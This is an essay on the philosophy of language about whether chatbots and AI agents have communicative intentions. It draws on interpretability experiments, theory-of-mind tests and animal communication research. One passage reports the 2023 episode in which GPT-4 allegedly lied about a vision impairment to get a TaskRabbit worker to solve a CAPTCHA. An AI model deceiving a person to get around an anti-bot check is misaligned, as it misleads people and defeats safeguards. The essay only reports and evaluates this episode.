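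A departure board can show "23:40" without having any goals. For the rail system behind it to have one, some internal state would have to select an outcome and guide the system's behaviour towards it. If the timetable server didn't respond, for instance, the system might look for the time elsewhere. Its goal could be just to complete the answer, without involving a traveller at all. Some philosophers doubt that AI systems have intentions, perhaps because intentions require consciousness. Tiehen reports a proposal by Mitchell Green and Jan Michel to require only an "objective" instead. This is a reasonable way to weaken the requirement, but the word is ambiguous. A training objective is a measure that engineers use to adjust a model, and the trained model need not pursue it, just as people need not want whatever natural selection favoured in their ancestors.

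**Goals about an audience.** The system might choose its words to get the traveller out of the bar by 23:20. It would then need to represent her as separate from the text and choose words for their effect on her. If she replied that she was staying for another drink, it might try a blunter message. It could do this without representing her beliefs if it had learned which messages make people leave.

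Suppose the system's goal is for the traveller to believe that the train leaves at 23:40. It has to distinguish between when the train leaves, when she thinks it leaves and what she does. If she wrote, "Good, so I have until ten past midnight", it would have a reason to correct her, even if she hadn't asked another question. Having such a goal requires theory of mind, the ability to represent other people's beliefs, desires and intentions and use them to make predictions. Tiehen takes no position on whether language models can have intentions of any kind, but argues that they can't have intentions about mental states because they have no concept of such states. Williams and Bayne also rightly separate the objection that chatbots lack attitudes from the objection that they lack theory of mind, since a system might have goals but no concept of belief.

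Bach and Harnish's repair doesn't remove this requirement. Even if the system only intends to give the traveller a reason to think that it believes the train leaves at 23:40, that intention is still about beliefs, including one it attributes to itself.

Finally, the system has to intend the traveller to recognise that it is trying to inform her, so that she can treat this as a reason to believe it. Suppose she has been asking for lines for a play set in a station, and then asks when the last train leaves. She may not know whether "23:40" is tonight's time or part of the script. A system with this intention could anticipate the confusion and make clear that it means tonight's train. To do so for the right reason, it would have to represent what she thinks it is trying to do. Critics object that infants and animals seem to communicate without such complex intentions.

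A speaker can tell someone something while hiding a further purpose. If a clerk tells a traveller that her train leaves at 23:40 because he hopes she will spend the wait in his brother's bar, he has still told her when it leaves. Strawson explained that a further effect of this kind is not part of the act of informing, because the speaker doesn't intend to bring it about through the hearer's recognition that he wants it. So a hidden commercial motive wouldn't by itself stop a chatbot from telling people things.

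The ladder sets out what it takes to have a communicative intention, but Recanati mentions a way someone might communicate without one. Perhaps an utterance only has to make such an intention manifest, and people can infer intentions that aren't there. Bach and Harnish hold that members of a linguistic community share a presumption that anyone who says something to someone is performing some recognisable speech act. A traveller who applied this presumption to the chatbot might infer an intention to inform her, and the reply would then count as communication whatever was going on inside the machine. Recanati doesn't settle whether it should count. Counting it seems too generous, because by the same reasoning a trail left by ants could count as communication to anyone who assumed that a person had written it.

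## Evidence on whether language models have communicative intentions

Nobody can observe an intention directly, in a person or a machine, so experimenters have to look for its effects. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists several roles that intentions play, following the philosopher Michael Bratman. An intention gives an agent the problem of how to achieve it, limits which other intentions the agent can adopt, and leads the agent to track whether it is succeeding. For example, a clerk who intends to get a traveller onto the 23:40 train has to work out how, can't also plan to send her home by the morning train, and will call out if she heads for the wrong platform.

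### Planning ahead

Some internal states of language models steer what the models write. Williams and Bayne point to the "function vectors" that Todd and colleagues reported in 2023. Each is a compact pattern of activity that stands for a task, such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital. Researchers can start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts by intervening on the pattern. Williams and Bayne think such states may play part of the role that intentions play in guiding action. But a function vector seems more like an instruction than a plan, since its presence doesn't show that the model works out how to reach a goal or checks the result.

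Research at Anthropic in 2025 on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets gives better evidence of planning. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed. In 25 poems, they also inserted features for a different final word, such as "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

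A model that produces one token at a time can still plan ahead. It can choose the word that will end a line of a poem, then write the earlier words to lead up to it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. The goal of ending a line with "rabbit" also does not concern a reader or any other person.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied how models settle on a topic by collecting 50 answers to each of eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. A model with only pre-training chose many different topics, while the post-trained version kept returning to a few. The researchers then started the answer themselves with words such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model was less certain how to continue than when it had been asked to describe haggis,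 and this held for all eight requests. The pre-trained model showed the opposite pattern. G. and Lindsey conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first word. The narrow range of topics doesn't establish this by itself, because a model could favor a few topics without choosing one in advance.

In a further experiment, they asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a request and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the model had freely chosen a food, they replaced what it had stored while reading the request with what it would have stored from a request to describe haggis. With the right timing, this made the model wrongly report that someone else had started its answer, in all eight domains. They also tried the reverse, writing the start of the answer themselves and then changing the stored material to match. In four of the five domains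 they tested, the probability that the model reported that someone else had written the start fell from at least 0.56 to below 0.01.

The model was evidently comparing its answer with something it had stored earlier, much as an agent checks whether it is doing what it intended. But the stored material came from a request that mentioned haggis, so the model may have been comparing its answer with what the user seemed to have asked for rather than with its own plan.

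### Disowning a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) largely avoids this problem by inserting a concept instead of another request. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the activity pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence. This made the model more likely to answer that it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind.

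The test covered 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for "bread" after the forced answer didn't have this effect, and the pattern for an unrelated word didn't account for it either. The effect depended on whether the model's earlier activity matched the word. People seem to recognise slips of the tongue in a similar way, by noticing that the word isn't the one they were about to say.

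A more modest explanation is that the model is only estimating how likely "bread" was, given everything that came before, including the altered activity. It could do this without representing any earlier state as an intention.

Other experiments test whether models can detect such insertions when told they might occur. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time, and it never reported one when nothing had been inserted. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false alarms, and detection was strongest in post-trained assistants.

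Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to introspection. They added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook this for an insertion, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. This suggests that the models detected something unusual but not what kind of thing it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open-weight models can often detect an insertion without being able to identify the concept, and tend to guess common, concrete words like "apple".

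These criticisms mostly concern whether models know about their own states. A speaker can have a goal without being able to report it, and Grice didn't require speakers to state their intentions. The "bread" result also depends on which concept Lindsey inserted, so a general sense that something is wrong can't explain all of it. It seems fair to credit some models with goals in a thin sense, since they have states that set an aim for the coming text and guide the words towards it.

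### Representing an audience

Suppose a commuter and a tourist both ask a rail chatbot how to get home. The commuter may need only the departure time, while the tourist also needs to know which station to go to. A chatbot that adjusts its replies accordingly may be tracking what each of them knows, or it may have learned only that questions from tourists usually get longer answers. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary what the user knows while keeping other cues fixed, and examine the model's internal processing as well as its replies.

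*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) also looks inside models, but with the model as the audience and a person as the speaker. It used probes to test whether a model represents what the sender of a message is trying to accomplish. The probes detected this purpose in all six models, from four families, even when the message never stated it. A control suggested that the probes weren't just detecting how warm the message was. Yet three of the six models responded by default to the literal content rather than the purpose. If a traveller writes, "I've missed the last train again", such a model might represent that she wants sympathy and still send her a timetable.

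So a model can have information about a person's purposes without using it, and having the information isn't enough for a communicative intention. The study suggests that whether a model uses it may depend partly on how readily the model offers feedback, as well as on how capable it is.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can predict how a text continues by inferring what its writer was trying to communicate. The model's representation of that intention can then influence what it writes, as a person's communicative intentions influence their words. But a model that continues a swindler's letter may represent the swindler's intention to deceive without having that intention, much as a novelist can.

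The distinction may be less sharp for the assistant character that post-training creates. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models are much more certain of the next token when they write as the assistant and when the preceding text is their own. The pre-trained version of Llama showed little of either effect. They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards being an agent that acts as that character. They may be right, but extensive training in one role could also explain the greater certainty.

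### What someone else believes

The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will predict that she will look in the basket. Tiehen reviews results on tests of this kind from 2023 and 2024:

- Bubeck and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed a version about a file that someone secretly moves to another folder.
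- Kosinski put GPT-4's performance on false-belief tasks at the level of six-year-old children.
- Strachan and colleagues found leading models at or above human level at several tasks, including recognising irony, but weaker at recognising a faux pas.
- Street and colleagues used questions with up to six nested mental states, such as what I know that you believe that I want. On the six-level questions, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and people 82%.

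Ullman found that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 do much worse, which suggests that it had memorised the standard versions. Several of the other researchers knew of this problem and tried to deal with it, and these models are also several generations old. Ullman's second objection applies to any model, however high its score. Psychologists treat the Sally-Anne test as a measure of theory of mind because of what they assume about how people solve it, and a model may solve it in some other way.

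Some researchers have therefore looked for beliefs inside the models. Williams and Bayne report that Marks and Tegmark (2024) found directions in the activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Pushing the activity along such a direction made the models treat false statements as true, and pushing it the other way made them treat true statements as false. So the models used this information rather than just containing it. Williams and Bayne consider such states somewhat belief-like and note that even cautious researchers treat belief as a matter of degree.

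This evidence concerns what a model itself treats as true, and not what it takes the traveller to believe.

### Moore's paradox

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, since it often rains without our knowing, but it is absurd to assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained this by saying that a person who asserts something implies that they believe it. It is not absurd for someone who is only reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet to add that they don't believe it.

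Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used this paradox to test whether models understand what asserting requires of a speaker. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models, using sentences about 200 everyday facts, such as whether a side gate is closed. Overall, the models judged the paradoxical sentences to make less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When the speaker, Robin, was reading the first half aloud, acceptance of the paradoxical sentences rose by 53 percentage points when models reasoned before answering and by 40 points when the same models did not, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences. The models were therefore responding to the kind of act Robin was performing.

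The researchers then asked whether these judgements came from reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They described twelve situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. In one set of questions, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. In another, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. A listener who reasons about the speaker should connect the two in this way:

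P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say the sentence in a certain situation, the last term is zero, and the listener should rule out that situation, however common it is.

Most models broke this rule. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what she would say, most of the models ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it is" and predicted that she would say it wasn't safe. But when asked to explain the paradoxical sentence, they accepted Robin's situation as a plausible explanation. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. They made this mistake less often without reasoning.

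Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,741 written reasoning traces. When the sentence came without context, the models rejected it in 70% of the traces by applying a rule, such as by naming Moore's paradox. The models did not work out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs in any of the traces, whatever the setting. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

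This seems right about how the models reached many of their answers, although reasoning traces don't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. It is less clear that this shows a lack of theory of mind. People might also give inconsistent ratings across so many unusual situations, and someone who has taken a philosophy course may well recognise the paradox without thinking about Robin.

### Tiehen's causal argument

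Tiehen argues that no test score could show that today's language models have the intentions needed for speech acts. His argument runs as follows:

1. Language models can't understand causal relations.
2. Theory of mind is a theory about what causes mental states and what they cause.
3. So language models have no theory of mind, and no concepts of belief or intention.
4. Performing a speech act requires intentions about the audience's mental states, including their recognition of the speaker's intention.
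5. So language models can't perform speech acts.

The claim about causation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that something happens from making it happen. Tiehen illustrates this with church records from Murcia in Spain, covering the years 1600 to 1836. Rain on a given day was 71% more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The researchers who studied the records think that this is because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. On this explanation:

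P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

"Do(prayer)" means someone makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been like. We can't tell from the correlation between prayer and rain alone whether prayer causes rain or drought leads to both. Pearl holds that a system can't infer causes from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard deep learning models start with none.

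Tiehen connects this to the mind with a small invented theory in which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who didn't know what "pain" and "anxiety" meant could learn it from each state's place in this chain, but only if they already understood "causes". He concludes that a chatbot handling a church's prayer requests could write "Please God, make it rain" at all the right moments without praying, because it would have no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

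Tiehen largely takes Pearl's claim for granted but acknowledges that some researchers disagree. One problem is that language models learn from more than bare correlations, since their training texts also include people's conclusions about causes, such as the explanation that drought leads to both prayer and rain. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only which words tend to occur near "causes". But then the dispute is about whether learning to use a word well can amount to understanding it, which Pearl's point about correlations doesn't settle.

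Pearl's claim also fits pre-training better than later training. As G. and Lindsey point out, a model in pre-training never sees the consequences of its outputs, because the next passage is the same whatever it predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a score that depends on its answer. If it randomly samples several answers to the same question, the question can't explain why one answer scores higher than another. This is close to a randomised experiment, and so to Pearl's "do" operator. A model that learns by writing programs and running them also gets feedback caused by its own actions.

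Learning by acting doesn't guarantee an understanding of causes, though. Tiehen notes that Pearl places most animals at the level of correlations, even though they constantly act on the world. Training could also favour answers that cause high scores without the model understanding why they do. And G. and Lindsey found that models begin to recognise their own text after training on fixed examples, without learning from the results of their own actions, so we can't assume that every change in post-training comes from acting. Still, if training can include interventions, Pearl's argument doesn't show that every language model must lack causal understanding, and we have to find out what each kind of training produces.

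The claim that theory of mind is a causal theory is also open to question. On a rival account, people understand others by simulating them with their own minds. Tiehen sets this account aside, but the process Andreas describes, in which a model predicts a text by representing its writer, seems closer to simulation than to applying a theory.

### Tiehen on the test results

If models have no theory of mind, Tiehen has to explain why they do so well on tests of it. He points out that people must infer mental states because they can't see them, whereas the words for mental states are visible in text. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as "crying". A model could learn how such words are used together and answer the test questions on that basis, without inferring any hidden causes.

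The Moore's paradox results fit this explanation fairly well, since the models often relied on a rule about sentences. The probe results in *They Infer What You Meant* are harder to explain this way, because the models represented a sender's purpose that no word in the message named. Tiehen could say that the models had learned subtler correlations between messages and later descriptions of their purpose. But if those correlations are subtle enough to stand in for an unstated purpose, using them starts to look similar to inferring a hidden mental state.

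Tiehen also argues that a model with theory of mind would use it everywhere, pleading, bargaining, threatening and lying to get what it wanted, and he finds little evidence of this. But three of the six models in *They Infer What You Meant* represented the sender's purpose without acting on it, so failing to use an ability is weak evidence of not having it. A model trained to be helpful may also have few goals that threats would serve.

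Tiehen accepts that regular deception in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence than test scores. In an often-cited early example from 2023, GPT-4 reportedly told a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari took this to show that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a theory of mind. Tiehen disagrees, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's argument that GPT-4 acted less independently than news reports suggested. A single story of this kind was never strong evidence either way, and the episode is now mainly of historical interest.

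### Is successful prediction enough?

Interpretationists, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, hold roughly that a system has an intention if attributing it, along with suitable beliefs and desires, reliably predicts what the system will do. They don't think we need to find the intention inside the system. Suppose the traveller assumes that the rail chatbot is trying to tell her how to get home. She can predict that it will correct her if she gets the time wrong and mention a replacement bus if the train is cancelled. If such predictions keep coming true, an interpretationist will say that the chatbot really does intend to inform her. We treat other people in much the same way, since we decide what they are trying to say without examining their brains.

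Critics reply that this attributes intentions too easily. Millière and Buckner describe a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now known as Blockhead. It looks up its replies in a store of good answers, written in advance for everything anyone might ask it. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. If they are right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Millière and Buckner think that language models are more than Blockheads, because they can flexibly combine patterns from their training to produce new text.

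Blockhead seems to show that being predictable in terms of intentions isn't enough for having them. But the experiments matter even to an interpretationist, because they show where predictions based on intentions fail. Anyone who treated the models in the Moore's paradox study as reasoning about Robin would have wrongly expected their two sets of ratings to agree.

The case for attributing intentions is also weaker for the higher-order intentions that Grice required. Treating the chatbot as trying to inform the traveller helps her predict a great deal. Assuming that it also intends her to recognise this changes her predictions only in unusual cases, such as when she might mistake a real departure time for a line in a play. None of the experiments above directly tests for this second intention. Street and colleagues' questions about nested mental states come closest, but a model can answer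 questions about what characters in a story want each other to think without intending its reader to think anything.

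## Simpler forms of communication in animals and infants

Grice's conditions seem to exclude many creatures that clearly communicate. A one-year-old who holds up her arms wants her father to lift her, but she probably doesn't intend him to recognise that intention. The same is true of much adult talk. A ticket clerk who says "23:40" for the fortieth time that evening may not be thinking about the traveller's mind. Bar-On (2021), in *How to do things with nonwords*, points out that researchers generally consider the reasoning Grice's theory requires too difficult for children under four or five, who already hold fairly sophisticated conversations.

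If children and animals can communicate without this reasoning, a chatbot's inability to reason this way wouldn't show that it can't communicate. But we would still need to know what children and animals have instead, and whether chatbots have it too.

### Moore's minimal account

Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, keeps the structure of Grice's analysis but argues that meeting its conditions takes much less thought. On Sperber's influential reading, if you point at the ground to inform me that we could dig there for tubers, I must understand that you intend me to believe that you intend me to believe this. Moore cites a study in which children aged 10 and 11 did no better than chance with thoughts nested this deeply, though much younger children understand pointing.

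Moore imagines early humans, before language, looking for tubers. One finds a promising patch of ground, but a companion some way off has the digging stick. She could walk over and take it, but that might antagonise him. She could point at the ground, but that achieves nothing if he isn't looking. Jumping up and down might make him look, but might not show that she wants something from him, or what she wants. Her best plan is to catch his eye and then point.

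On Moore's account, she has then performed an act of address, which directs her gesture to a particular audience, and produced a sign, which indicates the response she wants. She needs only two fairly simple aims:

1. that he attend and respond to her gesture;
2. that he look at the ground.

Moore argues that she meets Grice's demand for openness if she deliberately draws his attention to her pointing, thereby intending him to know what she is doing, and isn't trying to deceive him about either aim. She doesn't need to understand that beliefs can be false, or to think about his thoughts about her thoughts. On the ladder of four demands, she gets from goals about an audience to open communication without needing goals about what the audience believes.

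She does have to keep track of what he can see, but apes seem able to do this. Low-ranking chimpanzees, for example, prefer to eat food that a dominant chimpanzee hasn't seen. Moore uses this ability to explain how a creature with no concept of belief could inform others. It can get them to look at something, as orangutans and bonobos do when they point out a hidden tool that an experimenter needs in order to feed them.

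This explanation works less well for "The last train leaves at 23:40", because there is nothing for the traveller to look at. Moore allows that a communicator may aim for the audience to attend to a fact, but attending to the departure time of an absent train seems to involve thinking about when it leaves. This makes the account more convincing for requests and pointing than for most of what chatbots write. Still, if the account is right about the simple cases, Tiehen was wrong to hold that every speech act requires intentions about the audience's mental states, unless pointing and asking for things don't count as speech acts.

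### Showing without telling

Bar-On departs further from Grice. A dog that cowers in front of another dog shows that it is afraid, how afraid it is, what it is afraid of and that it is about to back away. The other dog can respond to this without working out what the first dog was trying to convey. In *Origins of Meaning* (2013), Bar-On argues that animals show their states of mind to an audience in this way without intentionally telling it anything. Such behaviour exists because of its effects on an audience, unlike the spots that mean measles.

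She doesn't want to count every signal whose meaning depends on context as a forerunner of language. That would include bee dances, firefly flashes, and even the tracks from which one animal learns that another has passed. Her category is meant to lie between these signals and the communication Grice describes, and to include only communication that depends on the animals' psychology.

In *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities*, Włodarczyk replies on behalf of the Griceans that accounts like Bar-On's explain what expressive behaviour is for but neglect the mechanisms that produce it. Włodarczyk also doubts that these accounts can explain how animals went from communicating about themselves and each other to communicating about a third thing. Alarm calls partly answer this doubt, but only while the predator is in view. A meerkat lookout watches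 the predator as it calls, so the others can see where the danger is as well as hear that the lookout is alarmed.

Bar-On's account may be harder for a chatbot to satisfy than Moore's. It does not require an intention to communicate, but there has to be a state of mind for the behaviour to show. A chatbot that writes "I'm worried you'll miss your train" learned these words from worried people and could produce them whether or not it has any state like worry.

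### Alarm calls

The best-known experiment on animal signals tested how vervet monkeys in Amboseli, Kenya, respond to alarm calls. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler recorded more than 100 calls and found that the monkeys had different ones for leopards, eagles and snakes. They then played the recordings when no predator was present. *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980) reports that the monkeys ran into trees when they heard a leopard alarm, looked up at an eagle alarm and looked down at a snake alarm.

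Other monkeys use the information in a vervet's alarm call, but their response doesn't show that the caller intended to inform them. A vervet that sees a leopard may call simply because it is frightened.

In *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (2012), Crockford, Wittig and colleagues placed a model viper on the paths of 33 chimpanzees in Uganda. A chimpanzee was more likely to give an alarm call if its companions hadn't seen the snake or hadn't been there for earlier calls. The caller's arousal affected how fast it called but didn't explain whether it called. Wittig commented in the Max Planck Society's *I know something you don’t know* (2011) that the chimpanzees seemed to understand both that they knew something the others didn't and that a call could provide the missing information.

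Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, ruled out the simpler explanation that callers were reacting to their companions' behaviour, since a chimpanzee that doesn't know about a snake may walk straight towards it. They replaced the companion with a hidden loudspeaker. As a chimpanzee walked along a path, it heard either a "rest hoo", a call unrelated to danger, or an "alert hoo", which chimpanzees give when they see a snake. About 26 seconds later, on average, it came across a model snake. The ten chimpanzees tested called more after a rest hoo, when the supposed companion seemed not to know about the snake. They were also more likely to look back and forth between the snake and the loudspeaker.

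The researchers also reanalysed videos of encounters with real companions. In 14 of 37 trials, a chimpanzee moved to where it could see both the snake and its companions and looked back and forth between them. It did this for an average of 55 seconds before the companions saw the snake and 15 seconds afterwards, and it never stopped before they had seen it. The warnings seem to have worked. Companions passed within a metre of the snake in 6 of the 15 trials without a signal, and in none of the 22 trials with one.

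Even so, Crockford and colleagues don't rule out that the chimpanzees saw their companions as being in danger rather than as lacking knowledge. Later results are also mixed. In *The motivation to inform others*, Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024) showed chimpanzees a large mechanical spider, which they couldn't have learned about beforehand. Nine males saw it once alone and then a second time, five of them in company and four alone. The second time, those in company looked at it for an average of 18.8 seconds and those alone for 9.75. Three of the five gave alarm calls, compared with one of the four, but this difference was not statistically significant. None of the companions had seen the spider before, so the study can't separate the effect of their ignorance from that of their presence.

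Chimpanzees probably adjust their warnings to what others have seen and heard. This supports Moore's view that an animal can usefully keep track of an audience without a full theory of mind, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees want others to recognise that they are being warned.

### Ape gestures and the Gricean reply

The strongest evidence of intentional communication in apes comes from gestures. Researchers on ape communication mostly rely on four signs that an animal is signalling in order to get a response:

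- **Audience checking.** The animal looks at its audience and adapts to what the audience can perceive. Chimpanzees gesture more to a person who is facing them and call more to one whose back is turned.
- **Waiting.** It pauses after signalling, as if to see whether the audience will respond.
- **Persistence.** It continues until it gets what it seems to want, and then stops.
- **Elaboration.** If one signal fails, it tries another.

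*Great ape interaction* (Scott-Phillips and Heintz, 2023) describes a video in which an ape mother tries to get her infant to cross a pond with her. She pulls on the branch where the infant is sitting, but the infant doesn't move. She comes closer and briefly puts a hand on her own back, a common invitation to climb on. This also fails, so she pulls the branch again. Finally she moves even closer, and the infant climbs onto her back.

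A research team centred at St Andrews University works out what ape gestures are for by recording which responses make an ape stop gesturing. If apes regularly stop presenting their backs once an infant has climbed on, they presumably wanted the infant to climb on. Researchers have identified scores of gestures this way.

These criteria exclude reflexes well, but they can be ambiguous. For example, *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* counted chimpanzees as safe from a snake if they were aware of it, up a tree, or more than 10 metres away. So a caller that stops once the others are safe in this sense may be responding to where they are rather than what they know.

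Scott-Phillips and Heintz accept that apes intentionally reveal their intentions, such as an intention to travel or play. But they argue that apes probably don't reveal an intention to inform, which they take to be the core of Grice's theory. Their evidence includes an experiment in which infants asked an adult for an object. In one condition, the adult misunderstood the request but accidentally knocked into some objects, so that the infant got the right one anyway. The infants still complained, apparently because they wanted the adult to understand them as well as give them the object.

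Nobody has shown this in apes, but Scott-Phillips and Heintz acknowledge that researchers haven't yet tried the most informative tests on them. Moore suggests looking at how apes respond when a gesture fails. An ape that understands what went wrong should work harder to attract attention if its audience didn't see the gesture, and try a different gesture if the audience saw it but misunderstood. This would be good evidence of communication in Moore's sense, but it wouldn't satisfy Scott-Phillips and Heintz, because an ape could do all this while caring only about getting what it wants. The dispute is partly about what "Gricean" should mean, but the infants' complaints suggest a real difference in what a communicator can want.

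### A signalling game without intentions

Signals can have content even if the creatures using them have no intentions. The philosopher David Lewis described a simple model of this in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later studied how such signals could arise through evolution and learning.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, leopard and eagle. A sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and either climbs a tree or hides in a bush. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver climbs when there is a leopard or hides when there is an eagle, and 0 otherwise.

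If the sender always sends A for leopards and B for eagles, and the receiver climbs on A and hides on B, every act matches the state:

expected payoff = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

If the sender instead chooses each signal by tossing a coin, the receiver learns nothing about the state. Whatever it does, it will be right half the time:

expected payoff = ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5

We can measure how much the signals reveal about the states by comparing how often each pair of state and signal occurs with how often it would occur by chance:

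information = Σ P(state, signal) × log₂ [P(state, signal) / (P(state) × P(signal))]

| | Signals track states | Signals chosen by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| P(leopard, A) | ½ | ¼ |
| P(leopard) × P(A) | ¼ | ¼ |
| log₂ of the ratio | 1 | 0 |
| Information over all pairs | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Expected payoff | 1 | 0.5 |

When signals track states perfectly, leopard with A and eagle with B each contribute half a bit, and the other two pairs never occur. A sender that is right 90% of the time transmits about 0.53 bits, and a receiver that follows its signals can expect a payoff of 0.9. The payoff also depends on the receiver using the information. If the receiver always climbs, a perfect signal still carries one bit, but the payoff falls to 0.5.

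The players don't need to agree on a code or understand the game. Suppose the sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball marked "climb" and one marked "hide". Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, sends the signal or performs the act marked on it, and puts it back. If the act matches the state, each adds another ball of the kind it drew. Suppose that in the first round there is a leopard, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws "climb", which is the right act. Each will now draw the same ball in the same situation with probability ⅔ instead of ½, so the next time there is a leopard, the chance of this successful combination will be 4/9 instead of ¼. Mathematicians have proved that in this game, such learning approaches perfect signalling in the long run with probability 1.

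Which signal goes with which state is a matter of chance, because A for eagles and B for leopards would work just as well. Once the practice is established, an A sent when there is no leopard is a false alarm, so the signal can be mistaken, like Grice's bus bell. Infant vervets make such mistakes too when they give eagle alarms to many other birds. But an urn has no desires, and neither player represents the other.

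However, we could translate A as "There's a leopard" or as "Climb a tree!", and nothing in the game favours either translation. Millikan calls signals that both describe and direct in this way "pushmi-pullyu" representations. So the game explains how a signal can come to be about leopards, but not what would make it an assertion rather than an order.

### Chatbots and agents as signallers

Suppose the last train leaves at either 23:10 or 23:40, with equal probability. If the rail chatbot reads the timetable and reports it correctly, its reply gives the traveller one bit of information about the train. If it has lost its connection to the timetable and always answers "23:40", its reply gives her no information about the train, even though the sentence is just as fluent. So some of a chatbot's replies can signal something about the world in this sense while others don't.

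*Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) treats it as trivially true that AI systems and people communicate in a broad sense common in biology. Communication in this sense is an exchange of information in which both the sending and the receiving were designed for that purpose. The paper reserves "genuine communication" for cases in which an audience recognises an open intention to communicate. This distinction seems sensible, and the rail chatbot meets the biological definition when its timetable is working.

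The chatbot meets some of the criteria used for apes. If the traveller writes that she doesn't understand, it will rephrase its answer, which is elaboration. It may check its audience by asking whether she knows the way to the station. It also waits for her reply, but only because the software stops the model at the end of each turn. An ordinary chatbot isn't persistent, because it does nothing if the traveller never replies.

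Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps and can use other software, come closer. Suppose one agent is arranging the traveller's journey and asks a booking agent for a seat. It chooses whom to ask, checks for a reply, asks again if none arrives, and rewords the request if the booking agent reserves the wrong train. Moore's act of address also fits agents better than chatbots. An agent may have to choose a recipient and make sure its message gets noticed, whereas a chatbot never has to get the user's attention, since the software displays its reply to someone already waiting for it. Millière and Buckner suggest that models which form their own sub-goals while pursuing a task may have something like communicative intentions in a limited sense.

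Behavioural criteria for intentional communication, such as checking for an audience or persisting when a signal fails, are weaker evidence of intention in language models than in apes. Researchers apply them to animals mainly to rule out emotional outbursts and fixed reflexes. A frightened animal might call whether or not anyone is listening, so checking for an audience first is evidence against those explanations. For a language model, the main rival explanation is that it has learned from human text how people check, wait, persist and rephrase. This explanation predicts the same behaviour as a real intention does, so observing the behaviour doesn't help us choose between them.

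Some of the criteria are weak evidence of communicative intent, because ordinary software meets them. A computer sending data over the internet typically waits for an acknowledgement, resends the data if none arrives, and stops once one does. It checks, waits and persists, but nobody thinks it has communicative intentions. Elaboration is harder to program by hand, but language models learn it from millions of conversations in which people explain themselves.

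Scott-Phillips and Heintz's explanation of why apes rarely communicate about distant things would mislead us in the same way if we applied it to chatbots. An ape can show that it wants to be groomed by presenting the relevant part of its body, but it can't easily provide such direct evidence about a termite nest that is out of sight. According to Scott-Phillips and Heintz, humans can communicate about such things because their audiences ask what the speaker wants them to know. A chatbot often writes about absent trains, but it uses a language that people had already developed, so this doesn't show that it has the abilities that made the language possible.

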